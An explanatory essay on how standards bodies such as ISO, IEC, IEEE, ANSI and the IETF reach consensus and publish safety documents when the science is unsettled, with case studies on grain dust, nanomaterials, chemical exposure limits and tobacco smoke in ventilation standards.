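# How Standards Bodies Handle Safety Claims That Science Has Not Settled

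## How standards bodies reach agreement and what their documents mean

A standards body is an organisation that publishes agreed technical documents on matters such as the pitch of a screw thread, the way to test a helmet, or how much current may leak from a kettle. The largest is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), does the same work for electrical and electronic engineering. Both have one member per country, a national standards organisation such as the British Standards Institution. The people who write the documents are mostly engineers and scientists whose employers pay for their time.

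Many of these documents concern safety, and committees often have to write them before the science is settled. A safety claim is unsettled when qualified researchers have examined the evidence and still disagree about whether something is safe. Examples include the health effects of weak radio fields, the soundness of an encryption algorithm and, more recently, whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend. A committee facing such a claim can agree on a text and overrule the objectors, or publish now and review the question later. It can also move the claim into a non-binding appendix, publish a document of lower status, or write the scope to exclude the question. The body's rules determine which of these options a committee may use and how much a reader can infer from the finished document about the dispute behind it.

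### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO standards are not binding in themselves and get their force from elsewhere, most directly from legislation. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 instructed the Secretary of Labor to turn existing national consensus standards into binding workplace rules within two years, without the usual public rulemaking. Other legislators leave standards formally voluntary but reward their use. In the European Union, for example, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

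Trade law also puts pressure on governments. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a country that regulates a product must generally start from the relevant international standard if one exists. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for both organisations' committees, refers to this agreement at the start and also lists the six WTO principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international. One of the six is "impartiality and consensus", so the way a committee reaches agreement affects the legal standing of what it publishes.

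Contracts are a more ordinary way for a standard to become binding. If a buyer cites a standard in a purchase order, supplying a product that falls short of it is a breach of contract. Courts also use standards when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care. American judges generally treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as proof. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios although few tug owners supplied them, reasoning that a whole industry's habits could be too lax. Even so, inspectors can end up enforcing a limit that a committee chose by ballot, without any legislature having looked at the evidence for it.

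### Disagreement about facts and about acceptable risk

Suppose a committee has to set a limit for a solvent vapour in workshops. Some toxicologists think ten parts per million damages nerves over a working life, and others think it does not. This is a disagreement about facts, and better studies could in principle settle it. Now suppose everyone accepts an estimate of one injury per 100,000 workers, but the committee splits over whether that is low enough. More research on nerve damage will not settle this, because the members disagree about what risk is acceptable, and the answer depends on what protection costs, who pays and who gets hurt.

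Guide 51, the ISO and IEC guidance for people who write safety standards, distinguishes estimating a risk from judging whether it is tolerable. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and it ties what is tolerable to the current values of society. Calling something "safe" therefore always involves a value judgement as well as an estimate. A limit in a standard combines the two in one number, however, and countries vote on that number. A country that votes against a limit of ten parts per million may doubt the toxicology or dislike the trade-off, but its vote is counted the same way in either case.

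### Who takes part, and the path of a draft

The current edition of the Directives gives ISO and IEC a single set of procedures for the first time, replacing a shared text with separate supplements. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, a circular to ISO's members and committees, said the edition would be published on 1 July 2026 and take effect on 5 October.

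Each country's National Body represents it and decides how much to take part in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every draft and contribute to meetings. An observer receives the documents and may comment. All National Bodies can vote on the last two drafts of an International Standard, whatever their status in the committee.

Drafting happens one level down, in working groups. Participating members and certain outside organisations appoint the experts, most of whom act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. ISO/IEC make each National Body responsible for considering all relevant interests in its country, so a toxicologist's or trade union's influence depends a good deal on what happens in a national committee before the international vote. Not-for-profit international associations can take part as "liaisons". Their comments get the same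 treatment as a country's, but they cannot vote.

A project can pass through seven stages:

1. Preliminary (optional). A committee may study a subject that is not yet mature enough for a standard. If no formal proposal follows within 24 months, the item lapses.
2. Proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must commit experts.
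3. Preparatory. The working group writes a working draft.
4. Committee. The draft circulates for comment, normally for eight weeks, and the committee revises it until it reaches consensus. The Chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree.
5. Enquiry. All National Bodies vote over 12 weeks.
6. Approval. All National Bodies vote again over six weeks, on a final draft that the committee can no longer change technically. A draft that passed the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips this stage.
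7. Publication.

The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The clock stops for interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether their results agree, but the clause has no similar pause for a committee that wants to wait for outside research. A long-running health study can take longer than the whole project, so a committee with an unsettled factual question will often have to agree on something, choose a lesser document or lose the project before the answer is known.

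### What counts as consensus

Before the enquiry vote, the committee decides by consensus, and its Chair judges whether consensus exists. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition" on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires a process that seeks to take all parties' views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

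Opposition counts as "sustained" only if someone expresses it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the "concerned interests" maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leadership decides case by case who the concerned interests are. If the leaders conclude that an objection lacks enough backing, they record it and continue with the draft. If it has enough backing, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". If the Chair still doubts that there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to proceed.

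One expert in a working group of thirty may have data suggesting that the solvent limit is too high. Whether the expert's objection counts as sustained opposition depends on how large a part of the affected interests supports it, and the definition does not mention the quality of the data. The data still matter because the process also calls for reconciling arguments, and a conscientious Chair will want an answer to a serious finding. But if the expert persuades nobody with standing in the committee, the rules require little more than recording the objection in the minutes. Outsiders may never hear of it, because participants are barred from commenting publicly on what others said at meetings, and only the leadership may speak publicly about the consensus reached.

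### Counting the votes

At the enquiry and approval stages, a vote decides the outcome instead of the Chair's judgement, and the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies. A draft International Standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

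These exclusions can decide the result. For example, in a ballot where all 40 voters are participating members, 20 might vote for the draft, 9 against, and 11 abstain. Excluding the abstentions leaves 29 votes. Support is 20 out of 29, or 69%, which meets the two-thirds requirement, but opposition is 9 out of 29, or 31%, which is more than a quarter, so the draft fails. If three of the nine negative votes came without technical comments, they are excluded too, leaving 26 votes. Opposition is then 6 out of 26, or 23%, and the draft passes with half of the 40 members in favour.

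When only participating members vote, any draft that meets the 25% limit on negative votes also passes the two-thirds test, because at least 75% of the votes are in favor. The two-thirds test matters when countries outside the committee vote as well. If ten participating members split six to four in favor and thirty other countries all vote yes, only 10% of the votes are negative, but the draft fails because only 60% of the participating members support it.

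Abstentions can hide scientific disagreement. ISO/IEC encourage a National Body to abstain if it has no national consensus or no expert input on a ballot, so a country whose own researchers are split is following that advice when it abstains and is left out of the count. The 11 abstentions in the example could come from countries with no interest in the subject or from countries whose own toxicologists are sharply divided, and the percentages would be the same.

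Requiring technical comments with a negative vote makes sense because the committee has to respond to every comment, and it cannot respond to a bare "no". The requirement suits disagreement about facts better than disagreement about acceptable risk. If a National Body accepts the toxicology but finds the remaining risk too high, it is unclear whether its reason is "of a technical nature", because the voting clause does not define the phrase. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's manager contacts the National Body, and if they cannot agree, the matter goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the committees. A delegation can probably avoid the problem by proposing a lower number, which looks technical enough, but then the record does not show the value judgement behind it.

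A National Body that loses can appeal within eight weeks. Appeals go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the organisation's council. The appellant can allege a breach of the rules, or argue that the decision is against the interests of trade or of "such public factors as safety, health or environment". An appeal about a draft standard is admissible only if it raises a question of principle or if the contents could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. Under the previous edition, by ISO/IEC (2024), a conciliation panel heard appeals that the board chose to pursue and tried to settle the difference. The 2026 appeals clause has no such panel, and the board hears the parties at its next meeting. Only National Bodies can appeal, so the lone expert with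 the solvent data would have to persuade one to act.

### How IEEE, ANSI and the IETF decide

The standards association of IEEE, a professional society for electrical and electronic engineers, also counts votes. At least 75% of a balloting group must return a ballot, abstentions must stay below 30%, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes. The invented ballot, with 69% in favour, would also fail under these rules.

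The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write American national standards and requires them to follow due process, which includes open participation, public notice, balance among interest groups, an attempt to resolve each objection, and a right of appeal. The usual criterion for balance on a safety committee is that no interest group holds more than a third of the seats. The ISO and IEC voting rules contain no such cap because votes are counted by country. ANSI describes consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. Its example of a numerical test is approval by two-thirds of those voting, with a majority of the group taking part. The invented draft would pass this test. Members must also learn of unresolved objections so that they can change their votes.

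The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical protocols, has no formal membership and avoids voting. Its working groups look for rough consensus, which Pete Resnick explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). A group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, even if it has not accommodated every one. A chair may ask the people in a room to hum for or against a proposal, but Resnick treats the hum only as a way to find out where the objections lie, after which the chair asks for reasons. On this view, a proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if the five have found a technical problem that nobody has answered. A proposal can also reach rough consensus with five in favour and a hundred against, if the group has already dealt with all the objections.

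This test works well for disputes that argument can settle, such as one over a flaw in a protocol. It is harder to apply when both sides have answered each other and the evidence is still thin, because the chairs must then judge the science themselves to decide whether an objection has been addressed. The ISO and IEC count doesn't require the Chair to make that judgment, but it treats a weak objection with a technical comment attached the same as a strong one.

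### What the documents mean

The main division within a document is between normative and informative text. Normative text can set requirements, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow. In ISO and IEC drafting, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Informative text gives background or guidance and sets no requirements, so a committee can print a disputed claim in an informative annex, or appendix, without obliging anyone to act on it.

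The second division is between types of document. Each has its own threshold for publication.

| Document | Requirements allowed? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes negative |
| Technical Specification | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | Simple majority of participating members' votes |
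| Technical Report | No | Simple majority of participating members' votes |

A Technical Specification is for a subject that is still under development, or for a draft that failed as an International Standard. In the invented ballot, the draft received 20 votes for and 9 against, so it cannot become an International Standard. If every country votes the same way again, its 69% support is enough for a Technical Specification, which can keep all the draft's requirements.

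ISO and IEC also allow a committee to publish competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided that they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. In principle, this lets two camps each publish their own answer. Each document still needs two-thirds of the votes, so both can pass only if some members vote for both or abstain on the one they dislike. Because the rule is about rival solutions, it fits two ways of building a connector more easily than two opinions about whether a vapour damages nerves.

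A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and lasts at most six years. Until recently, a draft that had failed its ballot as a standard could also be published in this form, but Rossi lists the removal of that option among the changes in the new edition. A simple majority is therefore no longer enough to publish a failed standard with its requirements intact.

A Technical Report is meant only to inform, so it may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, and ISO enforces this. ISO/TC 154's *Cancellation of ISO/TR 19626-3* (2024) records that a draft report from ISO's committee on documents in commerce and administration was rejected because it consisted of guidelines, which are recommendations. The working group proposed to cancel it and start again with an International Standard. The distinction was less strict a generation earlier. ISO/IEC's *Information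 technology — Guidelines for the preparation of programming language standards* (1998) was a Technical Report made up of guidelines, and its introduction strongly urged drafting committees to consider each of them.

ISO/IEC's *Type 1, 2, and 3 Technical Reports* (1995), an extract from the Directives of the time, sets out the rules for three types of report. A committee could publish a type 1 report by simple majority when a final draft failed to win the support it needed, or when consensus was in doubt. The foreword had to explain why the support was lacking, and the committee had to re-examine the situation within three years. Type 2 was for subjects still under technical development, and type 3 was for survey data and descriptions of the state of the art.

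Under the 2026 rules, a committee whose draft fails can revise and resubmit it, publish it as a Technical Specification, or cancel the project. If it publishes a Technical Specification, the clause on those documents does not require it to explain the failure in the foreword. The higher threshold is an improvement in one respect, since a bare majority can no longer publish over the objections of nearly half the committee. But readers learn less than they did from a type 1 report, which stated on its first pages that the members had disagreed and why. "TS" on a cover may mean that agreement failed or only that the technology is young. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) partly retains the older approach. According to CEN's *Technical Reports*, failure to reach consensus on a draft standard is still one of the reasons for producing a Technical Report.

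### How long a document stands

ISO used to give each International Standard a systematic review at least every five years to decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. According to OECD documentation of ISO's practice, the interval was three years for Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications. The 2024 edition of the Directives recommended but did not require regular review of Technical Reports.

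From 1 May 2027, stability dates will replace this system. A stability date is the year until which users can expect a document to stay unchanged, and the committee sets it according to the maturity of the subject. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. Each time the committee confirms the document, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, with no limit on the number of confirmations. A standard first published in 2028 would need a decision by the end of 2033. If the committee confirms it then, the next scheduled decision can wait until 2045, whereas the old rule would have required reviews in 2038 and 2043.

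The change is larger for Technical Specifications, the documents that committees use for subjects still in development. Their first review moves from three years to as many as five, and later reviews to as many as 12. Technical Reports change in the opposite direction and now get a fixed review date. These periods are maximums, so a committee that knows its limit value depends on disputed evidence can choose a date two years away. It can also reopen any document early. Rossi says the new system gives committees more flexibility and more responsibility, and warns that they will have to monitor their published standards more actively.

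Hamaoka (2026) reported in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a set of slides for the Japanese Standards Association, that reviews already under way would continue but no new systematic reviews would start after 5 October 2026. Stability dates do not apply until almost seven months later, which leaves a gap between the two systems, and as of July ISO had not issued its detailed guidance on the transition. Under the new system, all National Bodies will receive a list at the start of each year of the documents whose stability dates are about to expire, so that they can consult within their own countries. The committee responsible for each document then decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it, usually on the recommendation of one of its subgroups.

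## The case for acting by consensus before the science is settled

A committee that sets a limit before researchers have finished their work will sometimes get it wrong. Defenders of consensus standards accept this but argue that waiting is usually worse. Workers go on breathing a solvent vapour while toxicologists argue about it. Without a standard, each employer chooses its own limit, and most employers know less about the subject than the committee does. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), a study of American private and government safety rules, found guesses and "just plain arbitrary numbers" in both kinds. Cheit argued that standard setters could write almost nothing if they demanded scientific certainty about every variable.

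Defenders also point out that much useful knowledge is never published in a journal. Engineers who build or maintain a product know how it fails, what a safety device costs and which instructions people ignore. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drafted a rule on aircraft fire extinguishers in the 1980s, its analysts lacked a basic understanding of the different types of Halon, the extinguishing agent that the rule required. The FAA had earlier commissioned a study of hand-held extinguishers from an insurers' laboratory, and the person who supervised that study was working on the private standard for the same equipment.

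Agreement can also make people more likely to use a limit. IEEE ICES, the IEEE committee on electromagnetic safety, seeks a balance of medical, scientific, engineering, industrial, government and military members, and expects consensus among them to produce "practical science-based standards that are readily accepted and applied". By this reasoning, a moderate limit that industry follows may protect more people than a strict one that industry fights. The American record up to 1990 gives some support to this argument. According to Cheit, most rules from the two federal agencies for workplace and consumer product safety ended up in court, and few survived.

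Standards committees also have to try to resolve objections, and the losing side can appeal. A researcher who disagrees with a published paper can write to the journal, but nobody has to resolve the complaint. In ANSI's system, as Cheit described it, anyone who objected to the approval of a standard could take the complaint to a review board. Outsiders often attended the meetings of the private committee on gas heaters and could talk to the people writing the text, while observers at the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had to sit silently through many of the important staff briefings.

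Finally, a committee can present its answer as provisional. It can choose a lower-status document, admit in the introduction that the evidence is thin, and set an early date for review. Defenders would therefore judge a committee by whether its text made sensible use of what people knew at the time and whether the committee corrected it later. They think critics are wrong to ask instead whether the committee knew enough to be certain.

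### The engineers' record

The historian JoAnne Yates and the political scientist Craig Murphy trace the history of standard setting in *Engineering Rules* (2019). Organised standard setting began in the 1880s, when engineers wanted to prove their standing as professionals, according to CASBS's *Engineering rules*, a Stanford research centre's summary of the book. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by the legal history society ESCLH (2021), the engineers set standards that governments were rarely willing to set. By the 1920s they had begun to see their work as critical to prosperity and world peace, and after the Second World War they cooperated across Cold War divisions. Since 1990, newer groups have applied the same process to social and environmental harms. Yates described the result to MIT News as an "invisible infrastructure" of organisations between government regulation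 and market forces.

This history is good evidence that voluntary committees can get rivals to agree on things that governments leave alone, but it is weaker evidence about disputed safety claims. With a screw thread, almost any sensible pitch will do as long as everyone uses the same one, so most of the benefit comes from the agreement itself. But everyone can agree on a vapour limit that still allows nerve damage. Contreras, in a review also titled *Engineering Rules*, reads the book as the history of a movement rather than of any particular industry. That makes the book more useful for understanding why engineers trusted the process than for judging whether their safety limits were good.

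### Four products with two sets of rules

Cheit tried to judge that by looking for subjects on which a private body and a federal agency had both written a safety standard. Such pairs are rare, and the study covers four. It draws on 72 detailed interviews and committee records. Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations, so the results show roughly what the private system could do at its best.

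Reliable figures for costs and benefits did not exist, so the test was loose. A standard counted as reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and roughly in line with its costs.

| Subject | Private standard | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA): too lax | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): reasonable |
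| Fire safety on aircraft | NFPA: too strict | FAA: too strict |
| Woodstoves | Underwriters Laboratories (UL): reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: too strict |
| Unvented gas space heaters | American Gas Association's laboratories, through an ANSI committee: reasonable | Consumer Product Safety Commission: reasonable |

Public and private standards each came out ahead in two of Cheit's four cases. The common belief that private standards are weak held up in only one, grain elevators. For aircraft, the NFPA committee called for more fire extinguishers than the FAA did and apparently never discussed the cost. Cheit attributed this to the professional habits of safety engineers, who tend to ask whether a precaution is technically possible and let others consider the cost.

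The comparison supports the defenders most on timing, because the private standard came first in all four cases. Grain dust can explode when it hangs in the air, and NFPA set up a committee on it after a series of big explosions in 1919 and 1921. OSHA became actively involved only after December 1977, when explosions at three grain elevators and two feed mills killed 59 people in a week. It published its rule on the last day of 1987. Private bodies also revised their standards more often, making some provisions stricter and others more lenient. Federal agencies tended to treat a rule as a single chance to act, because changing it was so laborious.

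Grain dust is also where the private system did worst. A layer a hundredth of an inch thick can spread the flame from a small explosion through a building, so the main question was how much dust an operator could let accumulate. The NFPA standard required only that dust "be removed concurrently with operations", and committee members laughed when asked what that meant. One member said the committee would accept a number if somebody could justify it scientifically. But the same standard required operators to clean grain driers every 168 hours, an interval the committee chose because it is one week.

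Unlike the private committee, OSHA set a specific limit of an eighth of an inch, a figure that some companies already used. A National Academy of Sciences panel had proposed action at a sixty-fourth of an inch, which was itself a compromise. Industry opposed both. Cheit concluded that the private committee kept its wording vague partly because many members doubted that cleaning was the answer, and partly because a precise rule would help people sue elevator owners after an explosion. The committee gave the lack of certainty as its reason for not acting, which is awkward for defenders who say that committees must act because certainty is unavailable.

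Private bodies were also worse at finding out who was getting hurt. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collected data from hospital emergency rooms, while UL and NFPA relied heavily on newspaper clippings. Companies had little reason to share complaints that could be used against them in court, or to pay for research that would also help competitors. Difficult questions could stay open for a long time; the surface temperature of gas heaters was on the private committee's agenda for more than twenty years without apparent effect.

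Four pairs of American standards from the 1980s are limited evidence, and the verdicts on them depend on one scholar's judgement. One of the two private standards judged reasonable, the woodstove standard, is also doubtful evidence for consensus, because UL's own engineers wrote it and UL was willing to use its standards whether or not ANSI's wider review ended in agreement. The standard's quality may be due more to competent staff than to committees.

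### Nanomaterials at work

ISO's first report on workplace safety with nanomaterials better illustrates what defenders have in mind. Nanomaterials have structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, and at that size substances such as carbon can behave in unfamiliar ways. By June 2007 an inventory listed more than 400 products that used nanotechnology. Nobody could say with much confidence how exposure affected the people who were making and handling these materials.

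ISO's nanotechnology committee responded in October 2008 with a Technical Report, ISO/TR 12885, *Nanotechnologies — Health and safety practices in occupational settings relevant to nanotechnologies*. Its introduction described the health effects of new nanomaterials as "mostly unknown" and the human body's ability to respond properly to most of them as "essentially unknown". There were exceptions, such as carbon black, a pigment and tyre filler that industry had used for long enough to produce toxicological and epidemiological data. Available instruments could measure the particles in workplace air only to a limited extent.

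The committee took its first outline from guidance by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. It then compiled existing knowledge about hazards, ways of measuring exposure, and protective measures such as ventilation and respirators. In the scope, the committee wrote that readers should expect revisions and new safety standards as knowledge grew. The committee's chair, Peter Hatto, explained in ISO (2009), an announcement of the report, that standards were still in development and users needed the available knowledge in the meantime.

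ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Health and safety practices in occupational settings* (2018) replaced the first edition in December 2018. It added an annex on animal and cell studies and reported some progress, such as the finding that lung inflammation caused by nanoscale titanium dioxide and silver followed the total surface area of the particles more closely than their mass. This matters for setting limits, because a limit by weight treats a fine powder and a coarse one alike. But the committee still found "limited knowledge on chronic health effects", repeated that the science had many gaps, and again expected to revise the text.

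The lower-status document worked well here because it gave employers advice years before anyone could have justified a general exposure limit, and the committee did not pretend to know more than it did. The case was fairly easy, though. Enclosing a process or improving ventilation is sensible across a wide range of possible answers from toxicology, so the committee could give useful advice without deciding who was right. It could not have set a numerical limit on the dust a worker may inhale in the same way. The correction was also slow, with ten years between editions. The 2008 rules allowed this because they required no review of a Technical Report until its data were no longer valid or useful.

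### What should happen if the defenders are right

A strong technical objection should stop or change a document, even when only a few people make it. The rules do not guarantee this, so it depends on how chairs and members respond when someone presents a serious problem. In one discouraging example, some reviewers objected to UL's woodstove standard because it did not deal with creosote, a residue of wood smoke that builds up in chimneys and can catch fire. UL persuaded them to withdraw their opposition by assuring them that it would handle the problem soon, but it had still not done so when Cheit finished the book.

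Inspectors, courts and customers should also not treat a passage as a requirement if the committee marked it as background. About a third of NFPA's 1980 grain standard was appendix material, often because some members wanted a provision and others refused to make it binding. State fire marshals, who inspected the buildings, often gave the appendix the same weight as the main text, but the federal commission that reviewed OSHA's citations overturned some because they relied on the appendix.

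Reviews should correct provisional standards, as happened in 1980 when the grain committee moved several protections against sparks and overheating from the appendix into the requirements. Some members privately admitted that they were trying to head off regulation by OSHA. NFPA's standard for aircraft extinguishers, first adopted in 1956, had become practically useless by the late 1970s, before a 1980 revision brought it up to date. Regular review seems to work better when someone outside the committee is pressing for change, or at least when someone still uses the standard.

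A consensus limit records what the interested parties would accept on the evidence they had. Its defenders do not say that agreement makes a factual claim true, and new evidence has to come from outside the consensus process. ISO's nanotechnology committee acknowledged this when it called for collaborative studies by toxicologists, medical scientists and others to fill gaps in the evidence. Cheit, who thought private standards were better than their reputation, still wanted government to address what they left out and to pay for more research and injury data.

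The gas heater case shows how that division of labour can work. Unvented heaters can kill people with carbon monoxide, and European manufacturers already fitted a sensor that shut the heater off when oxygen ran low. The private committee would not require the sensor. Federal researchers tested it and convinced the Consumer Product Safety Commission that it was reliable. The committee added it to the private standard only after the Commission made it mandatory.

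## The case that consensus hides disagreement and favours those with most at stake

Critics of consensus standards mostly accept that committees have to act before the science is settled, but they object that the process hides doubts and gives more influence to those who can afford it. A limit that began as an informed guess can look like a scientific finding by the time it reaches inspectors and courts. The companies that would pay most for a strict limit often hold the best data, and they can send people to meetings for years.

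Their cases involve three failures. One is false agreement, where a committee publishes a clear rule and readers assume the facts are settled, although experts still dispute them. Another is vague wording, which everyone accepts because it commits nobody to anything definite. The last is obstruction, where opponents use the procedure to stop any document from being published.

### How a tentative finding becomes a firm limit

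In *Mandated Science* (Salter, 1988), the Canadian communication scholar Liora Salter drew on four case studies of standard setting to give an influential account of how false agreement arises. Mandated science is science "either produced and/or interpreted for the purposes of public policy" (quoted in Nerlich, 2014). Salter argued that such science takes on a certainty that the scientists involved would not claim elsewhere.

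This can happen without anyone lying. A committee setting a limit for solvent vapour, for example, might have studies comparing nerve function in workers exposed to 5 and 40 parts per million, but it needs one number that protects people over a working life. It has to choose which studies to trust, estimate what happens between the measured exposures, and pick a safety margin. It might arrive at 10 parts per million, but other reasonable choices would have led to 5 or 20.

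The qualifications then drop out as the text gets shorter. A journal article gives the sample size and margin of error and discusses other explanations. The committee's background paper may give the same study a paragraph, and the standard has only the number. Committee members who privately think the number is a reasonable guess also have an incentive to present it as what the evidence supports. If the committee admits that it chose ten parts per million because that seemed prudent and affordable, objectors will ask why it didn't choose twenty, and they may appeal or sue. Later committees and courts cite the standard, and some will treat its existence as further evidence that ten parts per million is safe.

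Government regulators are under similar pressure. Jasanoff's *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* described how American rule-making takes scientific claims apart and exposes their weaknesses, so the agency must then rebuild a plausible scientific case for its decision. But outsiders can follow much of that argument in the public record, which they cannot do with ISO and IEC meetings.

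Publication makes the original choices harder to see. In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) reviewed the sociology of standards, including research on how people stop noticing a standard once it succeeds. Suppliers might set their gas monitor alarms at ten parts per million, trainers teach that figure, and employers buy fans to match. After a few years, most people who rely on the limit have no reason to ask whether the committee considered five, and changing it would mean replacing equipment. But Timmermans and Epstein warned against fitting all standards into one sweeping story about globalisation or dehumanisation, and called for close study of what particular standards do.

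### Chemical limits and company data

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of workplace health specialists that, despite its name, has no formal ties to the US government. Its committee publishes threshold limit values, the concentrations of chemicals in air that it believes nearly all workers can breathe repeatedly without harm. Regulators in Japan, much of Europe and many developing countries have relied on these values. In the United States, nearly all of the 1968 values became legally enforceable after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

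In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), two independent consultants, Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, examined the published justifications for the 1986 values, which covered just under 600 substances. They found that the committee had relied heavily on unpublished company communications for 104 of the substances. For 15 of these, it had no other basis. Castleman and Ziem had to judge how much each communication mattered, and they acknowledged that other experts would draw up a slightly different list.

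Most of the originals were impossible to get. New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for them, and nine sent old documentation or comments. Dow Chemical sent nothing on any of the 33 chemicals it was asked about. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's former chair, admitted that some of the information had come by telephone and was never in writing. The studies that did turn up did not always match the committee's summaries. For one iron compound, the committee reported that a DuPont test on six rats had caused no deaths, but the study had also found shrunken testicles in all six. Castleman and Ziem could not tell whether DuPont had told the committee about the shrunken testicles.

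Specialists from Dow and DuPont joined the committee in the early 1970s, and ACGIH listed them as consultants without an official vote. Minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that they were mainly responsible for reviewing the evidence on major products made by their own employers.

The committee's handling of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, shows how industry could delay a stricter limit. In 1961 a Dow toxicologist published animal tests that found effects at 100 parts per million, and recommended a limit of 50. In 1966 the committee proposed cutting its limit from 500 to 50, at the suggestion of a scientist at the oil company Esso. Stokinger then met 50 industry representatives in Pittsburgh and was told that a limit of 50 might be too low. The committee put off the change on the advice of the same Dow toxicologist, and settled on 200 in 1971. Three years later, the public learned that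 vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, evidence the committee did not have in 1966. OSHA cut its own limit to 1 part per million that year, and the industry met it and soon resumed its growth.

In January 1968, the committee announced that it was considering a lower limit for tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. On 1 April, a DuPont employee reported that workers exposed above the existing limit had close to normal levels of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise the limit by a third. Castleman and Ziem found no written copy of the report, which seems to have been a phone call.

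The committee had few other sources of data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated workplace hazards across general industry, and university researchers depended on companies for money and access. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was "pathetic". Even in the 1980s, the committee spent most of its $30,000 annual budget on travel and lodging.

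Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, compared the limits with the human studies the committee had cited. They found 158 sets of data that gave both the exposure and the share of people harmed. Most of the sets with exposures at or below the limit showed adverse effects. The limits correlated more closely with the exposures in the studies than with the harm, which suggests that the committee based them partly on exposure levels industry had already achieved.

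ACGIH replies that governments and others misuse its values. Its *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* of March 1988 warned that the values "are not fine lines between safe and dangerous concentrations". Its *TLV/BEI Position Statement* adds that they "are not consensus standards", because a consensus body canvasses all interested parties and looks for a position they can accept. ACGIH presents its values as the opinion of independent experts who have reviewed the data. Its *Public Affairs and Communication Policy* (2022) also opposes adopting them as standards without analysing other factors, such as cost and technical feasibility.

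This is a fair objection to treating this case as evidence against consensus itself, because an expert panel's mistakes are weak evidence about ISO's voting rules or ANSI's limits on how many seats one interest can hold. But consensus committees also depend on manufacturers for data, so they too rely on evidence that nobody outside the company can check. Governments have also used the list despite its disclaimers. When OSHA updated its air limits in 1989, it left out 42 substances for which a federal research institute had recommended limits, solely because ACGIH had no value for them. A court struck down the update in 1992.

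### Tobacco smoke in a ventilation standard

The American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) works by consensus, with public review and a right of appeal. Its Standard 62 sets the amount of ventilation a building needs, and building codes often give it the force of law. The 1981 edition required two to five times as much ventilation where people smoked, which gave owners a financial reason to ban smoking.

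Litigation later made public many tobacco company documents, including Philip Morris memos about this standard. The company persuaded an organisation that writes model building codes to reject the 1981 edition. ANSI also declined to approve it, citing a lack of consensus after tobacco and formaldehyde interests objected. The stated aim of a 1991 Tobacco Institute research plan, quoted in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke*, was to encourage a ventilation standard and discourage a smoking ban.

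The 1989 edition of ASHRAE's ventilation standard largely dropped the distinction between smoking and non-smoking areas. It set a single rate for offices, 20 cubic feet of air per person per minute, and stated that its rates allowed for "a moderate amount of smoking". The committee had designed the rates to control odour. Richard Daynard, a law professor who led an anti-smoking group, had asked the committee to consider the health evidence and to let the group speak. The chair, John Janssen, did not reply, and later said that everyone knew the meetings were open. But he also said that Daynard's presence would "gum up the works" and make a consensus standard impossible.

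In October 1989, Janssen wrote in ASHRAE's own journal that ventilation alone could not effectively control the risk from tobacco smoke. The committee's table in the new standard gave a ventilation rate for offices with no such warning beside it. This is close to what Salter described.

Daynard appealed to ANSI and won in November 1990. Two months later, ANSI reversed its decision after consulting ASHRAE but not Daynard. The compromise was a statement in the foreword that the standard could not ensure that people would avoid all harm from tobacco smoke, but the foreword was not part of the standard.

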